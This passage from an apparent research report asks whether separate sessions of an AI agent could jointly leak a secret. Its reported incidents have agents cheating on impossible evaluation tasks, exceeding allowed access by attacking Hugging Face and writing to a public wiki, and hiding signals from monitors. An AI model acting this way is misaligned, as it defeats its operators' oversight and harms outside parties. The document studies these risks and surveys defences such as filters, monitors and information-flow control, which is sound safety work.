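In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) obtained a more positive result with a different game. A sender sees two words, learns which is the target, and writes a description of each. A receiver, a separate instance of the same model with no access to the sender's context, reads the descriptions and names the target. The researchers tested seven models on 300 word pairs. They ran each pair twice, with a different word as the target each time, and counted a success only if the receiver was right both times, so random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

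In one condition, the sender could write anything. In the other, the sender had to avoid any signal that an uninformed reader would notice, and a small model, GPT-4o mini, checked the descriptions for such signals. In the second column below, a game counts as a failure if GPT-4o mini flagged a description.

| Model | No restriction | Inconspicuous signals only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 91.67% |
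| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.33% | 38.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67% | 36.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33% | 23.33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 4.67% |

Senders often just stated the answer in the first column's test, so those results are less impressive than they look, and the second column is more informative. There, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always conveyed the choice to its copy, while the other models scored between 4.67 and 64 per cent. Scores can fall below the guessing rate because unfinished answers also counted as failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached the length limit while still working out what to write, so its score partly reflects that limit.

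The sender was instructed to communicate the target, and the receiver was instructed to look for it. The shop's support agent is instructed instead to keep the refund code private. An observer could run a copy of the same model and tell it to look for a signal, but that would achieve little unless the support agent was also sending one. Shirnin and Kudelya warn against assuming that the same behaviour arises in ordinary use.

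Each game also conveyed only one choice between two words, or at most one bit, so identifying a random four-digit code would take at least 14 such choices. The sender and receiver would have to agree on which part of the code each choice concerned, which the experiment did not test. Passing the check does not prove that a signal was well hidden, because the checker was a small model looking for obvious markers. The researchers also say that the boundary between an open signal and a subtle one is partly subjective.

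In a smaller test with three models, receivers picked up signals from a different model family 40 to 83 per cent of the time. Copies of the same model scored 100 per cent, but only because the researchers had chosen 30 word pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of being a copy.

### Dividing up a task

Copies that think alike have an obvious difficulty when they need to do different things. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call it the "symmetry trap" and derive a limit for a single attempt. Suppose N copies each choose one of K parts, independently and with the same probabilities. The chance that they all choose different parts is at most

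(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

Copies that share no memory are most likely to all choose different parts of a secret when each copy is equally likely to choose any part. Even then, the chance is only 50 per cent for two copies and two parts, and about 9 per cent (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.25) for four sessions and the four digits of the refund code. A focal point lowers the chance further because it draws the copies to the same digit. The chance that they all choose the same part, however, can reach 100 per cent.

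In one experiment, two copies of a model had to collect eight balls within ten steps, and a ball counted only if exactly one copy chose it. With random variation turned off, the copies never succeeded. Both chose the same ball, responded to the collision by changing their choice in the same way, and collided again. Labelling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the labels didn't specify which balls each copy should take.

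Asking each copy to predict the other's move helped somewhat. But these predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time when the copies had to choose different balls, compared with more than 90 per cent when they had to choose the same one.

Yuan and colleagues improved coordination by giving each agent a role and a fixed sequence of reasoning steps for working out who should do what from the scene in front of it. Success across their test environment rose to 99.6 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent for agents that used the same information to predict each other. Copies can therefore divide up work without exchanging messages if they have distinct roles and instructions to look for a division, but the shop's sessions have neither.

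In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared matching and choosing differently more directly. They gave 13 models one-round games and told each copy only that its counterpart ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 meaning the copies did as well as a standard game-theoretic prediction for players who cannot communicate. Several of the smaller, openly available models scored above 0 when both players gained by matching, but below −0.5 when they gained by choosing differently.

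The two commercial models in the study did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the seven kinds of game, including the one that rewards different choices. The limit above shows that copies choosing with the same probabilities could hardly have done so well. Some difference between the two prompts probably helped, perhaps numbering the players 1 and 2 or the payoffs each player saw. Sinishaw and colleagues don't identify the cause, and they say elsewhere that the copies had no player number to break the tie.

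Larger groups were worse at coordinating. In games with four to six copies and three possible actions, almost every model scored below 0 in nearly every kind of game. The researchers left the two commercial models out of these games because of cost, so the results do not show how well stronger models would coordinate. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found a similar failure in groups of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Most groups guessed too high together, then too low together, and never settled into different roles.

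### When copies share a store without knowing it

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave short arithmetic tasks to four copies of a model in each run. Two of the tasks were halves of one calculation, so neither of the agents assigned them could finish without a number that only the other could work out. All four agents could save values under names in a shared store, but the instructions presented it as part of each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

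A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, and both versions had 50 runs per condition. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra, with the original version first. The reminder is a clause in the instructions that told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting".

| Store | Reminder | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Runs in which both halves got the right answer |
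|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The reminder, an ordinary instruction about careful work, mattered mostly because it led agents to check the store again later. The two agents that needed each other's numbers always looked on their first step, when the store was still empty, and a partner typically saved its number one step later. With the reminder, 99 of 100 of these agents in the original version and 97 in the rebuilt one looked again after their partner had written, and found the number. Without it, none did. The reminder also made GPT-6 Astra more likely to save its number.

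Models differed widely in how often they read one another's entries. In the original version of the main study, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did so in all 40 valid runs, Claude Sonnet 5 agents in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents in none of 100. The last two figures were low because those models rarely or never saved a number for a partner to find, not because they avoided reading. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash got the right answer in all 50 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 48.

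The agents seem to have been keeping notes for themselves, and Abrahamsson and colleagues do not claim that they meant to communicate. With the reminder in place, GPT-6 Astra saved its number in every run, whether the store was shared or private. Of the 381 agents that read another agent's entry while working on half of a calculation, only 21 had referred to another party anywhere in their recorded reasoning.

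The zero for private stores is expected, because neither agent had the information to finish alone and only a lucky guess could have produced the right answer. The result confirms that the information travelled through the shared store, but it doesn't measure how well models coordinate without one.

Still, the comparison suggests that operators should look for danger in storage that sessions share. The model, tasks and instructions were the same in both conditions, and only access to the store changed. Stateless sessions with no common store are like the agents with private stores. If those sessions can all read and write to the same cache or notes folder, one session can learn what another has done, even if nobody intended the storage for messages. A shared cache played this role in the July 2026 incident that prompted the study.

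The experiment is a limited model of a leak because it involved no secret and using the store was part of the job. The task text also gave both agents the same names for the missing numbers, so they knew what to look for. At the shop, every session already has the whole refund code and needs nothing from the others to reveal it. A shared store could, however, give the sessions a record of which parts had already been revealed.

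Agents can also build common ground through repeated contact. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some pairs of agents learned to pass on a confidential fact after many rounds with feedback. A receiver without that history did little better than guessing, so this kind of learning depends on experience that stateless sessions lack.

### What splitting a secret would require

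To split the refund code, each session would first have to try to reveal part of it, against its instructions. None of these experiments tested whether copies would do that of their own accord. Shirnin and Kudelya told their senders to signal, the other games rewarded players for coordinating, and Abrahamsson and colleagues set tasks that an agent could not finish without another agent's number. The results therefore concern only what models can do when they have a reason to coordinate.

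The sessions would then have to reveal different parts of the code, and copies without roles or a shared store have done worst at this. Over thousands of sessions, chance variation could still produce different choices, so a failure to divide the code neatly might only slow a leak. But sessions that vary by chance act independently, so the sum bound limits their total leakage. To release true shares, as in Shamir's scheme, the sessions would also need a common random value.

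Strategic confinement, in which a single fact causes most of the harm, would suit copies better because they would only have to make the same choice. But the experiments on matching choices gave models a short list of options, and none of the experiments used a confidential record.

None of these studies shows stateless copies splitting a secret among themselves. But many of the failures come from smaller models, so they are weak evidence about larger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did far better than most models in the same study, and neither faced a test in which several copies with identical instructions had to reveal different parts of one secret.

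## Has it been observed outside controlled experiments?

There is no public case of separate agent sessions jointly disclosing a secret without a shared place to store information. Agents have coordinated on a large scale outside experiments, but those known to have done so had somewhere to leave each other messages. Private data has also left computer systems in pieces, but it was deliberately split so that it could be reassembled.

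### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case began at OpenAI with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden value. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. But the agents shared a package cache, an internal service that supplies software for them to install.

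Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the cache as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

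No outsider prompted the attack. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI notes in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents sought data held by Hugging Face to help them fool the automated scorer.

In the experiments on coordination, copies of a model struggled to divide up work because they tended to make the same choice. The agents in the incident could use the board to get around this, as copies did with a shared store in the small experiment that the incident later prompted. When a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, it picked a different name to distinguish itself. It then began handing out work, and while active it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues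 sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to it.

The agents still interfered with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause, and some agents refused to take part.

### Did any secret leave in fragments?

Most of what the agents wrote to the board was in fragments. Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files, each stored as hundreds or thousands of entries, alongside some 63,000 ordinary messages. But the agents split large files to fit the board's small entries, and they meant their peers to reassemble them. The board was also inside OpenAI's network, so these were not public outputs.

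Agents mostly passed on credentials whole. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. According to OpenAI's published timeline, the agent "reconstructed" them, which suggests they were not in usable form when it found them. But a single agent did this with material that was already public, so no secret built up over several sessions.

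Something closer to that happened on 19 July. According to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model found a signing key in the shared cache, along with material for decrypting it. Agents in earlier sessions had left both there, and the later agents had no memory of those sessions. The later agents decrypted the key and used it to regain administrator access. As in the exclusive-or example, neither part was much use without the other.

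Some data also reached the open internet. In a single evaluation run, an agent copied a private 16-megabyte archive, encrypted it and uploaded it to a public Hugging Face dataset in five parts. The encryption, rather than the splitting, hid the contents. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the research team at the security company HiddenLayer, also describes stolen data that the agents left in public repositories.

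The case closest to this report's question became public in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes almost a million public web links that agents created during the attack. Many of the links held a small piece of a program and led to the next piece. Outside researchers followed these chains of links and reassembled more than 80,000 programs and other payloads, some of which contained Hugging Face access keys. Some payloads were encrypted, and their decryption keys appeared only in other chains.

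So secrets were publicly available in pieces, and observers put them together. The agents had split up programs in order to run them, and the access keys were part of the contents. Unlike the faint traces in the refund-code example, each piece carried ordinary content and showed where to find the next, so an observer needed patience and some skill at decoding, but no statistics. The agents could also use the message board throughout, so the case is little evidence of what sessions can do without one.

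The links stayed public for more than two months. Hugging Face told the researchers that it had revoked all the access keys in July, so the ones they recovered no longer worked. That would have been too late if somebody else had already found and used them.

### How the companies found out

There were message boards before the one in July. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the cache asking other agents for a missing file, and more agents soon joined in. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the cache as a message board, but the responders advised that there was no need to stop it.

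The cache then stopped working on 4 July because the agents were using it so heavily. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages.

Erasing the board deleted its messages, but the model still tended to write new ones. According to OpenAI, the research model was in training while the earlier board existed, and that training rewarded improvised communication between agents. Training changes a model's weights, so a habit learned in earlier sessions can appear in later sessions that have no access to the earlier ones.

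Hugging Face detected the intrusion separately. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model helped sort the company's security alerts and that the combined signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had carried out the attack. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, connected the two events the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note.

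Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, blocked the ExploitGym test, removed the package cache from the research environment and withdrew the model. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

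### A public wiki as a message board

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also posted 18,000 messages to a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names they chose themselves. Researchers who studied the posts, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), believe the agents were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, and found a way to write anyway. The agents asked for test answers and pooled their results. OpenAI has acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident".

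Here many sessions did build something together in public. If each agent posts the answer to a different question, the wiki gradually becomes an answer sheet, just as a refund code can be revealed one digit at a time. Anyone can read each entry on its own. But the wiki was also a shared record that let agents see which answers were already there and which were missing, and the shop's sessions have no such record.

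### Product flaws that released data in tiny pieces

In two other cases, an outsider could make a single assistant leak private data bit by bit. The security company Legit Security described one in October 2025, in GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. The flaw could expose code and credentials from private projects. GitHub had fixed it that August by turning off images in the chat.

Radware, another security company, described the second in January 2026. It affected ChatGPT and could leak personal data, such as the contents of a connected mailbox, one character at a time. OpenAI had fixed it the month before by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT would open.

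These flaws show that a secret can get past a filter in small pieces if the filter checks each output for the whole secret. Each piece still revealed a lot of information. A random key made of letters and digits has 62 possible symbols in each position, so each character reveals about 6 bits. That is about 600 times the limit of a hundredth of a bit imagined earlier for an ideal filter, so such a filter would have blocked the first character. The leaks also needed no coordination, because one assistant had access to the data and an outsider decided what it should send.

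### Secrets published by accident

Separate sessions can also expose secrets without an attacker or a shared plan. In September 2026, about 13,000 internal screenshots were discovered on public GitHub, where agent sessions had accidentally published them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports credentials in publicly readable agent transcripts.

These are complete disclosures, since someone who finds a working password in one transcript can use it without needing a second. A large collection could still reveal more than its individual items do, for instance if one screenshot shows a customer's name and another shows the matching account number. This would be the kind of composition Patil and colleagues studied, and it could happen without the sessions coordinating.

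The table compares the cases.

| Case | How the information left | Did an outsider cause it? | Did sessions act together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board in OpenAI's cache | Credentials mostly whole, files in many pieces | No | Yes, through the board |
| Public links from the Hugging Face attack | Programs in pieces, some containing access keys | No | Yes, with the board available |
| German wiki | Whole test answers | No | Yes, through the wiki |
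| Copilot Chat and ChatGPT flaws | Private data in very small pieces | Yes | No |
| Screenshots and transcripts | Whole | No | No |

No row combines a secret in fragments with sessions that acted together without a shared place to write.

### Why the record would miss a quiet leak

This gap is at most weak evidence that such leaks do not happen. At OpenAI, agents set off alarms by scanning the network, overloading a service or using credentials in unusual ways. Hugging Face detected a break-in. None of these alarms relied on noticing that an ordinary output revealed a little about a secret, so a support agent that leaks through its choice of words would not set them off.

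Wijk and colleagues also had to start with conspicuous entries. The part of the cache that served as the main board contained about 20 million entries, and they concentrated on the 1.2 million that began with a marker the agents used for their messages. They checked the rest with the help of an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. This method is sensible for studying agents that talk openly, but it would not find a message hidden in small variations among normal-looking entries.

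Because there was too much material for people to read, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. They also know that some communication took place elsewhere.

Even conspicuous activity can go unnoticed for a long time. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how, within hours of the first report about the wiki, a German researcher named Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing other sites where agents had posted. He had told his own AI agent to look for the odd names and repeated phrases in the published data. A group he belongs to has since traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. *Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack* was written by someone with no particular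 experience in security, who used a coding agent to find surviving traces of that attack in about a day.

These searches worked because the agents had left recognisable signs, such as odd names and repeated phrases. Faint traces of a refund code contain neither, so finding them would take a specially trained decoder like those of Fairoze and colleagues. Nobody is likely to build one for an ordinary support agent without a reason to suspect it.

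The absence of a known case is strong evidence only if somebody would probably have noticed one. Suppose a person starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a leak of this kind has happened. If such a leak would come to light 95 per cent of the time, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 5 per cent. If it would come to light only 5 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 49 per cent. These detection rates are made up, since nobody has measured the real ones, but the lower figure seems closer to the truth for statistical traces.

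The record is somewhat more informative about deliberate coordination. The transcripts from July include the agents' private reasoning, where they often wrote bluntly about cheating and working together, so a plan to split a secret among sessions might well have appeared there. But OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion or the message board, and agents that used the board had no need to split a secret because they could simply post a credential for the others to read.

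## Can checking or narrowing each output stop the leak?

A quiet leak may never be detected, so an operator would want to stop it before the replies go out. The operator can check each reply for signs of the secret, or narrow what a reply can contain or what the agent knows when writing it. Checking works best when the secret leaks in recognisable pieces. Narrowing can also limit faint traces, but it usually removes more of the useful output than checking does.

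### How a filter recognises a secret

Many companies use data-loss filters, which scan outgoing messages and documents for confidential information. The simplest ones look for patterns, such as nine digits laid out like a US social security number. Patterns also match harmless numbers, so some filters then check whether the number appears in the company's records. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a filter that finds text fitting a pattern, then compares it with a table of up to 100 million rows of real records. A matching surname or date of birth nearby raises the confidence level of the match.

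That table lists the values the company wants to protect, so the company uploads hashes of them instead. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a value but hard to reverse. The company also mixes in a random "salt" so nobody can look the hashes up in a ready-made list. This works well for long values, but a four-digit refund code has only 10,000 possibilities. Anyone with both the hash and the salt could try them all in an instant.

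Hashing also makes the comparison all or nothing, because the hash of half a code looks nothing like the hash of the whole. The filter therefore cannot detect a reply that contains only the first two digits. The shop could add single digits to the table, but the filter would then stop nearly every reply with a delivery date in it. Even a filter that takes into account who will read a message must first recognise the value, and failures at that step caused most of the remaining leaks in the tests by Ogundoyin and Ikram.

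### Keeping a record of earlier outputs

A filter can detect a secret sent in pieces if it keeps a copy of what has already gone out. Waldrep's *One request looks clean. Five requests leak your AWS key* describes Pipelock, a filter for agents' network traffic. Pipelock adds each outgoing request to a buffer and rescans the whole buffer before letting the request through. It blocks any request that would complete a recognisable password or key. By default, the buffer keeps up to 64 kilobytes per session for five minutes.

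This should catch a secret whose plain pieces all leave within a few minutes, although Waldrep's article is the vendor's own account and reports no measured detection rate. The method also blocks only the last piece. If the refund code were leaving one digit at a time, the observer would already have three digits and only ten codes left to try.

Pipelock also estimates how much random-looking data each session sends. The default limit is 4,096 bits every five minutes, and exceeding it normally triggers only a warning because legitimate data can look random too. Since 32 128-bit keys would fit within that limit, the check is more useful against bulk theft than against the loss of one key.

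A five-minute buffer cannot connect sessions that are hours apart. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, tested a longer record on AI tutors that must not give away answers. A learner might obtain a solution over several sessions, or see the same problem worked through with different numbers. Their defence keeps a permanent ledger for each learner. Before the tutor sends a reply, a gate compares it with the ledger to work out which steps of the solution the learner could then derive.

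In tests on 60 problems, the ledger reduced leakage through renumbered problems from 58 to 8 per cent with one small model and from 100 to 18 per cent with another. Honest learners still completed 98 per cent of their problems. But when learners split up their requests, which is closer to the refund-code case, the ledger worked no better than a check limited to one session.

The tutoring ledger also has two advantages that the shop would lack. First, each ledger entry is tied to an identified learner, whereas one observer at the shop may pose as many customers, so the shop would have to track the code across everybody's sessions. Second, the ledger has a map of the steps that lead to each answer, but nobody has a similar map of the ways a code might affect a reply.

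Reading every session does not guarantee detection either. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several sessions, reports that a detector with the full log caught five of the 12 scenarios that a judge of individual sessions had missed. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) likewise found that joining fragments into one long text did not help, although a monitor that looked at how the fragments fitted together could identify them.

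#### What the record costs

Storage is the smallest burden, since 10,000 sessions at 64 kilobytes each take up 640 megabytes. Scanning is a larger one, because a filter that rereads the entire record before each reply would read about 50 million replies, counting repeats, by the time the shop had sent 10,000.

Privacy is a harder problem, because to find fragments of one code, the shop would have to keep and compare the conversations of thousands of people who only wanted to track a parcel. Waldrep mentions both privacy and scaling as obstacles to comparing sessions.

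The record is also a new place to find the secret. It collects in one file the fragments that an outsider would have to gather from thousands of replies, and the filter needs the code or its hash to compare them with. The voting agents that Patil and colleagues tested would create a similar target because they pooled their past questions and answers. A ledger that stored only how much had leaked would hold less, but somebody would have to estimate those amounts.

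### What an auditor can learn from the messages alone

Faint traces are a deeper problem, because even a complete record of the replies may not show whether they depend on the secret. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) works out how much can be established by a passive auditor, who reads messages without changing them. The paper assumes the auditor knows how common each private record is, how an honest agent would write, and the exact probability of every message, but not which private record the agent had when it wrote each message.

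Suppose half of the shop's customers have a disputed payment on file, and half of the agent's replies begin with "Hello" and half with "Hi". A random greeting leaks nothing, but if the agent has come to use "Hi" for every customer with a dispute, each reply leaks a full bit. The auditor sees the same even split in both cases.

In general, the leakage could be anything from zero up to

G = H(S) + H(Z) − min H(S,Z)

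Here S is the private record and Z is the message. The minimum is over every way of pairing records with messages that fits the known frequencies of both. G is one bit for the two greetings, but it would be 0.459 bits if one greeting appeared in two-thirds of the replies.

An agent can do its job correctly and still leak private information through how it writes its messages. Even an auditor who knows the right answer for each message cannot tell how much the messages leak, unless that answer determines either the whole message, which leaves no freedom in how to write it, or everything else in the private record, which leaves nothing more to reveal. In an experiment with a small language model, general-purpose monitors that saw only the messages did about as well as chance at recognising a sender whose messages revealed a private bit.

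An auditor who knew the exact probabilities and the private record behind each message could calculate the leakage. The shop's logs would not be enough, because the refund code is the same in every session and there is no other code to compare it with. The shop would have to run the agent with many invented codes and see whether the replies changed, which is how Fairoze and colleagues obtained examples for their decoders.

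### Reducing a message to a standard form

If the danger lies in the agent's freedom to choose its words, the operator can remove that freedom. Pandey and colleagues tried this in their experiment, where an agent reads a report of a technical incident and sends it along one of 16 routes, depending on the type and severity of the fault. The agent also writes a short summary message, but the receiving system uses only the route. The report contains administrative details that the agent must not disclose.

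Telling the agent to keep quiet about those details was not very effective. Nearly 19 per cent of its ordinary messages stated at least one of them. The messages leaked an estimated 0.26 bits about one private yes-or-no detail, compared with 0.74 bits when the researchers asked for the details.

The remedy is a small program between the agent and the receiver. It reads the route from the message, discards the rest, and sends a fixed text for that route, or a fixed rejection if it finds no valid route. Only 17 different messages can get through. When the route is right, the fixed text depends only on the incident, so the private detail can affect the output only when the route is wrong.

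Pandey and colleagues turn this into a limit. If the private detail B is equally likely to be yes or no for every route R, and the agent chooses the wrong route with probability ε, the fixed message C satisfies

I(B;C|R) ≤ 2ε

The agent misrouted 115 of 8,192 incidents, or 1.4 per cent, so each message could leak at most 0.028 bits. This limit applies even if the agent is trying to leak, because it could reveal more only by misrouting more incidents, which an operator can count. The receiver made the same decision with and without the program in all 57,344 comparisons.

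The 0.028-bit limit applies to a single message. If every message concerned the same private detail, the summed limit would allow a full bit to leak after 36 messages. The 0.028 figure also assumes that the detail is evenly balanced, and a more general formula gives 0.163 bits.

The greater drawback is that many recipients need free text. If the shop's agent chose each reply from a menu of 20 standard ones, its choice would carry at most 4.3 bits, and far less information about the code if the right choice never depended on the code. The agent could then tell a customer that a parcel will arrive tomorrow, but not how to fix a particular kettle. Lampson's masking had a similar drawback.

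### Monitoring everything that leaves

Metere still allows free text but tries to clean it. Every outgoing message passes through one checkpoint, where ten stages remove unusual formatting, block recognisable credentials, reword sentences, and delay or cancel messages. A ledger also limits how fast suspicious data may leave for each destination, using an allowance that refills over time. The monitor estimates how much hidden information a message could carry and subtracts that from the destination's allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

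Metere tested the monitor by sending random bits through known covert channels and measuring how many a receiver could recover. Across eleven text channels, the monitor reduced capacity by an average of 60.2 per cent with default settings and by 100 per cent with every stage active. The default is weaker because several stages only raise an alarm until the operator has seen how they would affect normal traffic. In images, the monitor could only limit one channel, to three bits per image.

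The 100 per cent applies only to the channels that Metere built, and an accidental trace may not resemble any of them. A stage that rewords a message but keeps its meaning also keeps any trace in that meaning. In the tests by Fairoze and colleagues, for example, the secret affected which numbers a model wrote in a list, and a faithful rewording would not change those numbers.

Full enforcement also has drawbacks. Sending messages at a fixed pace makes users wait, and the monitor is designed to overestimate hidden information, so it can hold up harmless attachments. An optional stage has a second language model rewrite each message, which adds expense and delay and gives attackers another model to manipulate.

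### Messages that must pass a verifier

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) describes a small program, called the verifier, that lets a message into the conversation only if it has the required layout, fits an agreed policy and comes with evidence, such as a cryptographic proof, that the agent produced it in the permitted way. When several messages would be equally acceptable, random numbers from a public source help determine which one is used, so the agent has less choice.

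This makes it possible to certify a limit on how much a conversation leaks in total. The total is at most the leakage through the choices the rules leave open, plus an allowance for channels the verifier does not fully control, such as timing. Limits on separate turns can be added up even if each message depends on earlier ones, provided that each limit holds for someone who has read everything so far. The certified limit is only as reliable as the estimates of those allowances.

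Tailor also shows that an agent free to pick among M equally acceptable messages can convey log₂ M bits. With four acceptable plans, it can convey two bits, however carefully the verifier checks their format.

In the strictest tests, the estimated leakage was 0.0636 bits, and no decoder did better than guessing. Against a simulated attacker that adapted its strategy, the highest estimate was 2.585 bits, enough to identify one of six equally likely values. In broader tests with openly available models, decoders beat guessing by about 35 percentage points on planning and negotiation, where many different answers are acceptable, but by only 2 points on summarising.

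A full proof took a median of 27.53 seconds per turn, too slow for a customer waiting for a reply. Proving only about one turn in six reduced the median for the other turns to a third of a millisecond. It is also unclear how much the proofs contributed to the measured results. In a comparison of simpler defences, decoders did no better than guessing when messages had a fixed layout alone, but beat guessing by 31.5 percentage points when messages were unrestricted. The proofs mainly confirm that the agents used the layout.

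### Tracking the data instead of the words

All these defences act after the agent has read the secret. Fairoze and colleagues argue that as long as a secret shares the context with the text being generated, the output carries some information about it. Information-flow control therefore starts earlier, by labelling each piece of data. It passes the label on to anything derived from that data and blocks any output whose label doesn't allow the recipient to see it. In Lahjouji and Colaco's survey, it was the only mechanism that addressed both compositional leakage and inference across a session, the two risks that existing work covered least.

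Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind called FIDES. A label can be a list of permitted readers. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. A request at the shop might go like this:

| Step | Who may read what is now in the context |
|---|---|
| A customer asks where a parcel is | Anyone |
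| The agent looks up the parcel | The customer and staff |
| The agent opens the refund settings, which include the code | Staff only |
| The agent tries to send the customer a reply | FIDES blocks it, because the customer is not on the list |

The block applies even if the reply mentions only the parcel, because FIDES assumes that every part of the context influenced the model's wording. This caution is reasonable, since nobody can tell exactly which parts did, and a secret may have left faint traces in the reply.

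FIDES can avoid the block by storing the refund settings in a variable. The model sees the variable's name but not its contents, so the context still contains only what the customer may read, and FIDES allows the reply. Because the model never reads the code, its wording cannot carry information about it. Costa and colleagues tested variables only as a way to keep untrusted text away from the model, so they did not measure this benefit for secrets.

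The shop would also have to change its setup. It puts the code in the agent's standing instructions, which FIDES treats as public by default. If the shop labelled those instructions "staff only", FIDES would block every reply to a customer, so the shop would have to move the code to a separate tool or file that the agent rarely needs. It would also have to apply the check to final replies, because FIDES normally checks only the agent's use of tools.

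Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 tasks in four simulated settings, including banking and travel. It stopped every attempt to hijack the agent with malicious instructions. But with GPT-4o, FIDES with checks completed only 50 per cent of tasks on average across the settings, compared with 84 per cent for an ordinary agent without checks and 42 per cent for the ordinary agent with checks added. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, made better use of the variables, raising completion in travel from 41 to 68 per cent.

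FIDES also falls short of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. It controls where data goes, but someone who can see which tools the agent uses may learn something from its decisions. For example, the agent might pass a customer to a supervisor only if a confidential file contains a warning. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive, because it would rule out most visible actions once an agent had read anything secret.

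### Why useful answers need exceptions

If the support agent checks refund codes, its answers have to depend on the secret, like a password checker's. A strict rule would block those answers, because the agent can't assume the person asking is on staff until it has checked the code.

FIDES has a way to make such exceptions. A separate model with no tools reads the protected data and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The label on a yes-or-no answer records that it can carry at most one bit, and the operator can decide to let answers of that size through. The tested version of FIDES did not include this feature.

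An exception that allows one-bit answers can reveal the refund code in 14 answers if the observer may ask any yes-or-no question. If the observer may only ask whether a particular guess is correct, finding the code takes about 5,000 tries on average. The operator therefore has to specify which questions the exception covers as well as how long the answers can be.

The labels also don't record how many answers an agent has received. When FIDES combines two labels, it keeps the stricter one. Yes-or-no answers have equally strict labels, so an agent that has received 14 of them has the same label as an agent that has received one. Limiting the total leakage would require a separate count, such as a leakage budget.

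*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system in which ordinary code intercepts every attempt by the agent to write or share something. The code allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to banned ones. For anybody else, an isolated language model compares the proposed message with the protected records and decides whether it is safe. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless this model makes a mistake.

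With FlowSeal, the agent leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent of sensitive items across eight kinds of attack and completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks. Among five defences that relied on instructions or model-based filters, the highest completion rate was 75.9 per cent, but that defence leaked up to 54.7 per cent of sensitive items. FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from 9.2 to 10.9 cents and the running time by 37 per cent.

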